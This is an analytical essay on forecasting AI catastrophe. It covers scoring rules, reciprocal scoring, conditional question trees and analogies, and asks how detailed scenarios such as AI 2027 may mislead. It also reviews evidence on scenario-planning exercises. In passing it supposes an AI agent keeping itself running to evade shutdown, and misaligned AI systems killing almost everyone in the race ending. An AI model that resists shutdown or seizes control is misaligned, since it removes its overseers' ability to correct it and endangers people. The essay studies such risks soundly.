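The 1997 group estimated how likely a nuclear weapon was to be used in combat, an event much closer to an AI catastrophe. The table shows their average answers and what their 10-year figures would imply over longer periods if the risk stayed constant. The formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the 10-year risk and *n* is the number of decades.

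| Years from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Implied by their 10-year figure | Other participants | Implied by their 10-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts gave a lower probability of nuclear war in the first 25 years than the other forecasters did, and none occurred, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same estimates of the total risk from 1997 to 2047 and from 1997 to 2097. Tetlock and colleagues therefore conclude that knowing who forecast better can't reduce the uncertainty about a nuclear war by 2047 or 2097.

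The experts' answers fit together better, and we can check that without waiting to see whether a war happens. The others' averages imply that the risk falls steeply after the first decade. Some of them may have believed that, but people also tend to underestimate how quickly a small risk adds up. Averages exaggerate the problem somewhat, because when members of a group disagree, their average long-term forecast can be lower than their average short-term forecast implies, even if each member is consistent. A consistent forecaster can also start from a wrong estimate. Still, an author who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance by 2035 and a 6% chance by 2100 should be able to explain why the danger nearly disappears after 2035.

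Tetlock and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had begun between 1997 and 2007. The experts would have averaged 0.85 and the others 0.73. That single event would have made the experts score worse than the others instead of better, even though their knowledge and forecasts were unchanged.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score to discourage forecasters from dismissing cataclysms. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. If a catastrophe occurs, a 10% forecast scores 2.3 and a 1% forecast scores 4.6, which is twice the penalty. This gives forecasters a better incentive than the Brier score does, but it still can't show which forecaster was right while no catastrophe has occurred.

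Old predictions about technology could in principle supply a longer record. Coefficient Giving, a funder then called Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of long-range forecasts, published in 2018, but found it difficult to learn from. Many long-range forecasts are too vague to grade. Others concern quantities that a government agency measured reliably at the time but may have since stopped measuring. *How feasible is long-range forecasting* extrapolates from a tournament with much shorter questions and finds the data compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods. A former prediction-market trader replied that feasibility depends entirely on the subject, since anyone can predict that the Sun will exist in ten years. The results on proliferation and borders support this view.

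### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward good forecasters, so researchers have looked for things they can score sooner. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters predict what another skilled group will forecast, and the organisers can score them as soon as that group has answered. If the groups can't coordinate and both take the question seriously, the best way to guess the other group's answer may be to work out the right one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament in which participants predicted one another's forecasts as well as events.

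This scoring rule measures how well people know the views of other skilled forecasters. That is useful because someone who badly misjudges those views may have missed the arguments behind them. But the rule can't detect a mistake that both groups make. Suppose the true risk is 10% and both groups believe it is 1%. A forecaster who answers 1% gets a perfect score, while one who has worked out the truth and answers 10% gets a penalty of (0.10 − 0.01)², or 0.0081, so the rule rewards people for withholding the most useful information.

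The Mathematical Olympiad question shows how reciprocal scoring could reward a shared error. Someone who predicted in 2022 that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result by July 2025 would have received a perfect score, even though AI achieved that result. Scoring against the experts would have helped only a little, since they gave it 8.6%. One surprise doesn't prove that either number was unreasonable, but both groups erred in the same direction on all four AI results, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded anyone who erred with them.

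People can also misread forecasters' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether and when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, so panellists had to predict other people's judgement as well as the technology. The Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, the report that launched the panel, because of an error involving another question that asked for predictions of others' views. titotal, who also criticised AI 2027's timelines model, published an explanation of the mistake.

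Readers can easily mistake a forecast of how panellists will answer for the probability of the event itself. A panellist may be sure that progress by 2030 will be moderate but expect 30% of colleagues to call it rapid. The panellist then answers 30%, which a reader could take as a 30% chance of rapid progress, even though the panellist thinks there is almost no chance of it.

Reciprocal scoring may work better for choosing between policies. Morris suggests asking each of two teams with strong records to predict how the other would rank a list of policies. A government could use the results to see which policies skilled people tend to prefer, but their agreement wouldn't prove that the policies would work.

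### Looking for informative early questions

Another approach is to choose better near-term questions. To build a conditional tree, forecasters start with the event they care about, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and look for earlier events that would most change its probability. They can then look for still earlier signs of those events.

Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and is considering two questions about 2030. The first is whether an AI agent will keep itself running on outside computers for a month while people try to shut it down. The second is whether a model will score above a certain level on a mathematics test.

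| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average change in the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent evades shutdown for a month | 40% | 35% | 10% | 12 points |
| Model passes the mathematics test | 40% | 21.5% | 19% | 1.2 points |

In both rows, the two possible risks average 20% when weighted by the chance of each, as they must if the forecaster is consistent. The question about the agent is ten times as informative, even though the mathematics test would be easier to grade. Someone who filled a scenario with test scores because they are easy to check would learn little about the danger.

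The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to search for questions of this kind. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The participants looked for events by 2030 that they expected would change their beliefs most. Moving a sceptic from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 208 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That equals 16 independent hits of the kind the official saw.

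An informative question may bring the two sides closer by one measure and move them further apart by another. If an agent evaded shutdown for a month, a concerned forecaster might go from 20% to 35% and a sceptic from 0.12% to 1%. The absolute gap would grow from about 20 points to 34, but the relative gap would shrink, with the concerned forecaster's estimate going from 167 times the sceptic's to 35 times. Organisers should decide in advance whether they want to reduce the absolute gap or the relative one.

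The method is also hard for sceptics, who have to distinguish 0.07% from 0.12%. Morris notes that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then to exaggerate them. In the nuclear study, the scale had no values between 0% and 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The Institute has been testing methods such as asking people to compare a danger with the risk of being struck by lightning. This might make estimates more consistent, though they could still be wrong.

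The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains something close to a tree with one branching, based on the speed of AI progress until 2030. The median expert gave a 2% chance of AI killing more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. A reader who gives rapid progress a 30% chance would put the overall risk at 4.4%, and would raise it to 10% on learning that progress had been rapid. Anyone who accepts the experts' figures therefore has good reason to track the speed of AI progress before 2030.

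But no near-term result can settle the question these figures address. If all the experts overlook the same safeguard or the same danger, 2% and 10% could both be wrong by a factor of ten, and watching progress until 2030 wouldn't reveal it. A tree measures how forecasters expect to change their minds. If they all assume that a dangerous system will first misbehave in public, but it does so inside a company that doesn't disclose it, they may go through every question on the tree without seeing a warning.

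Organisers can at least check whether people change their minds as they said they would. Morris reports that the Institute wants to ask tournament participants to update their long-term forecasts once the answers to the short-term questions are known. If a participant said they would double their estimate after a certain event, but the event happens and they don't change it, their original answer was a poor guide to what they believed.

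### Choosing an analogy

Forecasters can also look at what earlier technologies did. The Institute asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's scale of technological impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, while level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. In spring 2026, experts gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance.

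In the summer of 2025, the largest group of the superforecasters thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade, like credit cards. Nine months later, the largest group compared it to electricity. They may have been right to change their minds, but an analogy that shifts so much in nine months partly reflects recent news about AI, so it isn't independent evidence about where AI is heading.

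Electricity is a popular comparison because it took decades to raise productivity measurably. Sarma and colleagues describe how people who expect slow change use such cases to argue that AI will also spread slowly, held back by regulation and the need to reorganise firms. People who expect fast change reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that advanced AI could help firms overcome the obstacles to using it, which electricity could not do.

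Even if AI spreads through the economy as slowly as electricity did, that may be irrelevant to the risk, because an AI company could lose control of a system that hardly anyone outside the company has used. Two forecasters who agree that adoption will be slow could therefore both underestimate the risk.

Analogies can't supply the missing base rate either. A common rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened in *n* comparable cases is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). If AI belongs with ten great inventions, none of which killed a tenth of humanity, the rule gives it about an 8% chance of doing so. If it belongs with a hundred, the chance is about 1%. Someone who compares AI with the rise of humans might look at what happened to the other large animals, and would get a much higher figure. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which cases the forecaster chooses. A list of past technologies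 also can't include one that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it.

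## Whether detailed stories inform or mislead

When people have no base rate for an event, they may judge its likelihood by how easily they can picture it. Critics therefore worry that detailed scenarios, which make a future easy to picture, also make readers too confident in it. Each added step makes the whole story less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen, but it may also make the story more convincing, because the steps explain one another.

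The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Ten steps that are each 80% likely give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader could reasonably find every step likely even though the story has about an 89% chance of being wrong somewhere.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
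|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

AI 2027 has many more than 20 steps, so it was almost certain to be wrong in some details. Its authors knew this, but people disagree about whether readers also expect such errors.

### Why added detail can be convincing

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe asking 93 people in October 1980 what would happen if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. That is impossible, because every match he wins after losing the first set is also a match in which he loses the first set. People expected Borg to win, so the longer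 description sounded more like him.

Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. One group's list included the possibility that he had killed an employee. The other group's list added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police. In the first group, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than the man being a drug addict. In the second, 50% did, even though he could have killed the employee for many other reasons. Scenario authors often supply motives too. In AI 2027, for example, China steals an American model because the leading US company is close to automating coding.

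Details seem to mislead people more when they are causally linked. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, and 58% chose the second answer, which cannot be more likely than the first. Only 29% made the same mistake when the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man being over 55. A story in which each event leads to the next may therefore mislead more people than a list of unrelated predictions.

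Some critics thought participants had merely misread the questions. The best-known example concerns Linda, a fictional woman whose description fits a feminist better than a bank teller. People who see both options might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". But in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins quotes a reply describing a version in which each person saw only one of the two options. People still ranked "bank teller and feminist" as more probable, with an average rank of 3.3 against 4.4 for "bank teller", where 1 is most probable.

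However, the effect doesn't always appear. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,032 participants to repeat a later study. They found the effect for Linda but not for James, the other character they tested. In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the lesson to futurists and asks how many details they add to their predictions. The warning is fair, but the James result suggests that some details won't make a prediction more convincing.

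### What imagining a future does to forecasts

Simply picturing an event can apparently change some forecasts about it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no difference in either experiment.

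Philip Tetlock's experiments are much closer to professional scenario work. He described them in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised them on Econlib (2006). Tetlock asked political experts to consider different ways Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

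Suppose an expert gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up, then considers four separate ways it could happen. Each seems plausible, so the expert gives each one 15%, for a total of 60%. If the expert still thinks Canada has an 80% chance of staying together, the probabilities add up to 140%.

LeCompte reports in a review of *Expert Political Judgment* that adding detail made the problem worse. The effect was also stronger for scenarios about change than for those in which things stayed the same. Dividing every answer by 1.58 would bring the Canadian total back to 100% but would still leave too much weight on change.

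The experts most affected were those Tetlock calls "foxes". They consider many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. When Tetlock pointed out the error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had developed during the exercise. Open-minded people may therefore be more easily misled by a good story than people who dismiss it at once.

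A total above 100% is always a mistake, but it doesn't show which numbers are too high. The experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so in these cases the exercise made their forecasts worse. But LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited and adds that political experts already tended to overpredict change. Forecasters have often underpredicted change in AI, and imagining how AI could reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad might have improved the superforecasters' forecasts.

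### When a detailed path stands for many others

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland defended AI 2027's level of detail. He said the team wanted the story to be "as plausible as possible" for its level of detail. On the largest questions, such as how far the government would get involved, the team chose what it thought most likely. It then had to fill in many details that it knew were unlikely. For example, it gave the story's misaligned AI systems (those with goals their developers didn't intend) one specific set of goals, to which Lifland recalled the team assigning a chance of maybe 10% or 20%.

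A story like this can represent many similar ones. Suppose its conclusion depends on only three of its ten steps, and each of those three has an 80% chance of happening regardless of how the other seven turn out. The exact story might have an 11% chance, but the conclusion has a 51% chance (0.8³).

In AI 2027's "race" ending, AI systems kill almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. Lifland thinks the choice of weapon hardly matters, because by then misaligned systems are running everything. Readers who find the bioweapon far-fetched therefore haven't found a serious flaw in the forecast. The ending does depend on the systems being misaligned, so doubting that is a more serious objection.

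Max Harms makes a similar distinction in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He doubts that China would have stolen the American model by February 2027, but he thinks China might have begun to nationalise its AI companies by then, which could provoke the same American reaction. He therefore concludes that the theft doesn't matter much to the story.

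This defence is reasonable, but it can excuse almost any error, because authors can decide after a miss that the step wasn't important. They should say in advance which steps the conclusion depends on. AI 2027 may depend on quite a few. One critic argues that nobody can predict when a line of research will produce results, yet the story requires several research advances in quick succession. If a takeoff in 2027 required four advances, and each had an independent 60% chance of arriving on time, the chance of all four would be 13%. But late advances might only delay the takeoff, so this objection gives more reason to doubt the date than the danger.

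Writing in detail can also expose problems that a summary would hide. The team tried for a while to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. In a summary, the team could have written that the US slows down and solves the problem, and nobody would have noticed the gap. However, a failed draft is weak evidence that no such future is possible. The team later made a long pause more believable in another scenario by adding verification technology.

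Detail also helps critics say exactly where they disagree. Harms went through AI 2027 section by section. He called it "very wrong" to treat the leading company as three or more months ahead of its rivals, and he doubted that China would begin a big nationalisation effort in mid-2026. He could not have made either objection if the scenario had said only that competition would be intense. Events have since supported both, but they are only two of his many objections, so they don't show that he is the better forecaster.

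### Why the likeliest story has too few surprises

An author who always writes down the most likely next event will end up with a story that is too smooth. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so the author leaves it out. But between April 2025 and the end of 2027 there are 33 months, and the chance that it happens at least once is

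1 − 0.97³³ ≈ 63%

The story without the event is probably wrong, since it has only a 37% chance of being right, but it is still much more likely than any single alternative. A story in which the event happens once, in a particular month, has about a 1% chance. Adding a surprise therefore makes a story less likely to be exactly right, even though it makes the story more typical of how the future tends to go.

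Harms considers AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth" and compares it to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because they imagine every step going well. A war over Taiwan or new tariffs on chips could delay AI progress, for example. Some surprises would speed progress up, but Harms thinks others could slow it down by more, so leaving out all surprises makes the story too fast. Lifland agrees that the team probably should have included more strange events, but he says critics could then attack each one as unlikely and would usually be right.

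### Why the title said 2027 when the medians were later

Scott Alexander, who rewrote drafts of AI 2027 to make them more engaging, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the previous summer. Other team members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that events had an 80% chance of moving more slowly.

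The most likely year for an AI milestone can differ from the median year because the milestone could arrive far later than expected but can't arrive before today. The invented probabilities below show how.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 or earlier | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 16% | 20% |
| 2028 | 14% | 34% |
| 2029 | 11% | 45% |
| 2030 | 9% | 54% |
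| 2031 | 7% | 61% |
| 2032–2035 | 15% | 76% |
| After 2035 or never | 24% | – |

Here 2027 is the most likely single year, with a 16% chance, but the median is 2030, the first year by which the total probability passes 50%. AI has an 80% chance of arriving after 2027, so a story set in that year is also an 80th percentile fast scenario. Someone with these beliefs could honestly use all three descriptions, but a reader who sees only "2027" could easily think the author expects AI to arrive that year.

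Harms found the same pattern in public forecasts of AGI on Metaculus and Manifold, where the most likely date was around the end of 2027 and the median was 2031. He predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and wished its authors had warned readers about this more prominently than in places like a footnote. Their note about the medians came seven months after publication.

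The team also had a practical reason to keep the date. Alexander admits that it would have been "annoying to change", and Lifland says that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The computing-power figures were easier to adjust. Detail can therefore make a forecast harder to update, because changing one date means rewriting many scenes. That is a disadvantage for a project that took more than a year in a field that changes as fast as AI.

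The title made the date even more prominent. Kokotajlo had wanted to call the scenario "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 story about 2026. He later said that another candidate, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. One reader replied that this would have been misleading too, because only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence looks like.

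### Whether more scenarios, probabilities or labels help

A second ending can show readers that the first isn't certain. Lifland says the team worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were, and that they also wanted to show what success might look like. Harms considers the race ending the only realistic one and says the "slowdown" ending contains many "wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't object to hopeful stories, but he thinks authors should label them clearly. Lifland partly agrees, since even in the slowdown ending the company has only a few months to test its AI systems and can't be sure they are safe.

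The two endings also leave out the possibility that Chinese AI is safe. In one, both American and Chinese AI systems are misaligned, and in the other only the Chinese ones are. A critic noticed this omission, which makes American victory and human safety look like the same goal. Adding an ending helps only if it varies the assumption that matters to the reader's decision.

Tetlock's results suggest that contrasting scenarios can create a new problem. When his experts considered many futures, they gave them probabilities that added to far more than 100%. Readers of five scenarios might make the same mistake, especially if the scenarios come without probabilities. Organisers could ask readers to divide 100 points among the five and a sixth option, "something else", so that giving more to one future means giving less to another.

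Some evidence suggests that a warning helps. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training, which took about 45 minutes, taught people to imagine more possibilities and use decision trees, but also warned them not to overpredict change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100%. The probability training taught them to look at comparable past cases and average several estimates.

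The table gives scores for people who worked alone. The scores use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the conditions they analysed, Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training improved forecasting accuracy, but probability training improved it more. This is encouraging for people who want to use scenarios carefully. But the scenario training combined imagination with warnings, so the results don't show which one helped. The questions also stayed open for an average of 102 days, and the forecasters weren't reading a polished story about the end of the world.

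Giving a probability at each branch point would let readers work out how likely the whole story is. Suppose a scenario has three forks and takes the more likely branch each time, with a 60% chance. The full path then has only a 22% chance (0.6³). AI 2027 could have given a probability at the fork between its endings. Its authors considered the race ending more likely, but a reader choosing between two links might assume the chances are equal. If the authors disagreed, they could have printed a range. These numbers would still be opinions, and they would cover only the forks the authors thought of.

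The easiest remedy is to label the date. The label for the invented forecast above could read "Most likely year 2027, median 2030, 20% chance of arriving this early or earlier." It should appear wherever readers first see the date, because many will never read a footnote or a co-author's blog.

It is unclear whether a label would be enough. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and he counts this as an advantage. It may be one if readers had been ignoring a real danger, but the feeling could be just as strong if the danger were small. Publishers could test how much it affects forecasts by randomly assigning readers to the full story, the story with a label, or a one-page summary of the same claims, and asking them for probabilities before and after reading. If the full story raised estimates much more than the summary did, the storytelling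 probably caused the difference.

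## Whether exercises improve decisions

If exercises are valuable for what participants learn, participants should make better decisions afterwards. Researchers can test this, but they need to distinguish between participants enjoying a session, changing a belief, making a different decision, and making one that leads to a better result. An official might enjoy a tabletop exercise about AI-assisted hacking, come away more worried and move $5 million into network security, but spend it on the wrong systems. Enjoyment is the easiest of these outcomes to measure, and a better result is the hardest.

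Most of the research so far concerns scenario planning in business and public agencies.

### What controlled experiments have found

The best-known experiment is about framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. For example, managers may like a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" and reject one that "cuts 400 of 600 jobs", although the plans are identical. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people who have worked hard on scenarios may simply feel better about what they chose.

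*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) examined the choices people made when asked to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Participants used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, which perform well across the whole range of possible futures. They seem to have done so mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

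A robust choice isn't always the better one. Suppose one fishing plan earns $10 million in a good future and $1 million in a bad one, while another earns $6 million in both. The steady plan earns more on average only if the good future has less than about a 56% chance. But if the bad future would wipe out the fish, the steady plan may be worth choosing even when that future is unlikely. The result is therefore more encouraging for people who plan for catastrophes than for those who plan for ordinary business risks.

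*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) came closer to measuring results. Participants played a business simulation in which one strategy worked at first and then stopped working. Players who imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had been very successful with the old strategy.

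However, switching was always the right move in this game. If scenario planning makes people more willing to change course in general, it would hurt them in a game where the old strategy was still best. An experiment would need both kinds of game to show that scenarios help people recognise when to change.

### Experts judging real investments

Students and game players have little at stake, so it matters whether the effects also appear among experienced people. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) examines three one-day workshops at US transport agencies, which had invited executives, planners and other experts to advise them on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years.

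The experts filled in a questionnaire about the investments before they saw any scenario. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, with a similar mix of professions in each. In the morning, the experts discussed their scenario and judged which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, they heard from the groups that had worked on the other scenarios. In two of the workshops, they answered the original questions again after each stage.

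At one workshop held at a port, 71% of the experts' judgements changed after they had worked with a single scenario. The changes were usually in the direction the scenario suggested. For investments the group considered useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% for all investments. For those it considered wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% for all investments.

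This result is mixed for scenario planning. Experts were assigned scenarios at random, and the questionnaire asked them about the next 30 years, not about the scenario. Some experts may have discovered a new use for a rail line. Others may have started to treat their assigned future as the likely one. Many AI tabletop exercises use only one scenario, so their players could easily make the same mistake.

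Experts who were certain of a judgement beforehand changed it only 37% of the time. Phadnis and colleagues point out that this could be partly an artefact, because someone who already supports an investment with complete certainty can't become more favourable. But Healey and Hodgkinson's successful players were also harder to influence. Leaders of large organisations have often been successful for a long time, so an exercise may have the least effect on the people whose decisions matter most.

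The port experts' average confidence barely changed after they heard about all the scenarios, staying at about 81%. In earlier experiments with students, confidence fell after scenario use in one and rose in another.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Its 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, which gave 351 recommendations.

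| Strategy | Before | After several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1, build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Option 2 | 15% | 15% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Option 4, set aside funds for that type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

A shift of 15 points away from the least flexible option is substantial for one day's work. But the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited, so the researchers couldn't form a control group. A day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios. The questionnaire also told the experts how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at the desired answer. And 351 recommendations from 27 people are much weaker evidence than 351 from as many different people, because one person who came to like flexibility could change 13 answers.

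Even if the scenarios did cause the shift, flexible plans aren't necessarily better. American civil engineers had rated much of the country's transport infrastructure as poor, and an agency that keeps money in reserve isn't spending it on repairs. The experts also only gave advice and weren't accountable for the agencies' decisions.

### Why there are so few experiments

Planners have at least 23 distinct methods for creating scenarios, and researchers have tested few of them. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, think that many scholars avoid experiments as unrealistic. An exercise inside a company depends on the company's history, its internal politics and the people in the room, all of which an experimenter tries to remove or control.

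Derbyshire and colleagues reply that doctors test individual treatments even when a disease has many causes. They recommend using case studies to suggest how an effect arises and experiments to check whether it does. Earlier researchers used both methods to study whether success makes managers cling to old strategies. They found the pattern in company archives, then ran an experiment in which two groups did the same task, but one was told that its company had done well and the other that it had done badly. The group told of success was less willing to change.

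Studies of AI exercises can randomly assign participants to take part in the exercise or not, which makes the groups comparable. They mostly can't use random sampling to make their results apply to a wider population, since researchers can't recruit a random selection of people such as national security advisers. A trial with volunteers could therefore show that an exercise worked for them but leave doubt about whether it would work for a president's closest advisers.

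Derbyshire and colleagues also argue that researchers should repeat the idea behind an experiment in new settings instead of copying it exactly, because no two organisations are alike. They even endorse the view that such a repetition can't fail, since a different result may only reflect a different setting. That view is too generous, because if every disappointing result can be explained this way, no number of experiments could show that exercises don't work. Researchers could avoid this problem by stating in advance in which settings they expect an effect.

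Testing these exercises is also difficult in practice. In a reply to critics, Derbyshire and colleagues accept that the number of participants needed rises quickly when researchers try to find out which part of an exercise works and for whom. Online experiments make recruitment easier, but they lose much of the group discussion that is supposed to produce the benefit.

### Shell, Vietnam and a pandemic

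Experiments are rare, so people who defend exercises usually cite anecdotes. The most famous is about Shell, whose planners, led by Pierre Wack, presented scenarios in the early 1970s in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices rose sharply. When this happened in 1973, Shell is supposed to have reacted faster than its rivals because its managers had already thought it through.

The story may well be true, but it rests heavily on people who worked for Shell. Phadnis and colleagues cite Wack's own 1985 article for Shell's success. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that scenario planning helped Shell significantly outperform others, citing a 2005 article whose lead author, Peter Cornelius, had been an economist at the company. Wack and Cornelius knew what had happened inside Shell, but they had reason to be proud of it. Nobody knows how Shell would have done without the scenarios,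 and one company's success in one crisis could have had many other causes.

Similar stories exist about other companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits a scenario about a deregulated, global market with convincing the delivery company UPS to invest in retail shops. The article also calls the evidence that scenario planning affects executives' judgement "almost nonexistent".

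In other well-known cases, an exercise seems to have given a good warning that its audience didn't act on. In 1964 senior US officials took part in two Joint Chiefs of Staff wargames about Vietnam, Sigma I and Sigma II. In the games, bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up, and the US was drawn into a larger war. In March 1965 the US began a sustained bombing campaign and sent its first combat troops.

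The Sigma games show that officials can receive an accurate warning and go ahead anyway. But the officials weren't necessarily foolish to discount the games. An official in 1964 could reasonably have doubted that the Americans playing the North Vietnamese leaders knew how Hanoi would behave. The games look like much better evidence now that everyone knows how the war went.

A more recent example is Crimson Contagion, which the US Department of Health and Human Services ran from January to August 2019. Federal agencies, 12 states and many other organisations responded to an imaginary flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report from that October, which the New York Times made public in March 2020, described too little money, shortages of medical supplies and confusion over who was in charge. The government had fixed few of these problems when Covid-19 arrived.

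Officials had only about three months between the draft report on Crimson Contagion and the first confirmed American case, too little time to build new mask factories. They could, however, have settled who was in charge, which requires few resources. The White House later cited an executive order on flu vaccines as its response to the exercise. So the exercise may have changed a decision, but that decision did little to help against a coronavirus.

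### Why famous exercises are a poor sample

Few people outside the health department would know of Crimson Contagion if Covid-19 hadn't followed it. Remembering exercises for this kind of reason sometimes makes them look more useful than they are, and sometimes less.

Suppose governments hold 200 exercises, each about a different danger, and act on the findings of 100 of them. Ten dangers from each group of 100 later arrive. Preparation prevents a disaster in eight of the ten cases where governments acted, while all ten of the other cases become disasters.

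| | Exercises | Dangers that arrive | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government acted on the findings | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| Government ignored the findings | 100 | 10 | 10 |

In this example, governments listen to the exercise half the time, and listening usually prevents a disaster. But a journalist who looks back at only the 12 disasters will find that the government ignored the exercise in ten of them, or 83%, and could easily conclude that governments almost never listen. The eight successes are hard to see because nothing dramatic happened.

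In business, by contrast, the reported cases often favour successes, because companies and consultants like to talk about them. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticises the scenario planning literature for its many apparent success stories, which don't show how the method works or when it fails, and recommends careful studies of failures.

O'Keefe and Wright, in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, describe a chief executive who stuck to his strategy despite a scenario exercise and strong pressure to change. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, compare a successful exercise with a failed one and argue that interviews beforehand can reveal whether an organisation is ready to listen. If they are right, organisers could avoid wasting effort on organisations that aren't.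 But anyone who already knows which exercise failed can easily find warning signs in the interviews. A better test would have interviewers rate 30 organisations before the exercises and then see which ones changed.

Another way to avoid selection bias is to look at everyone who had to do an exercise. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Only some reported concrete changes in their investments, business models or risk management, and many treated the scenarios as a formality. Companies may have made other changes without reporting them, but they had a reason to advertise any that would please investors, so the modest result is still informative.

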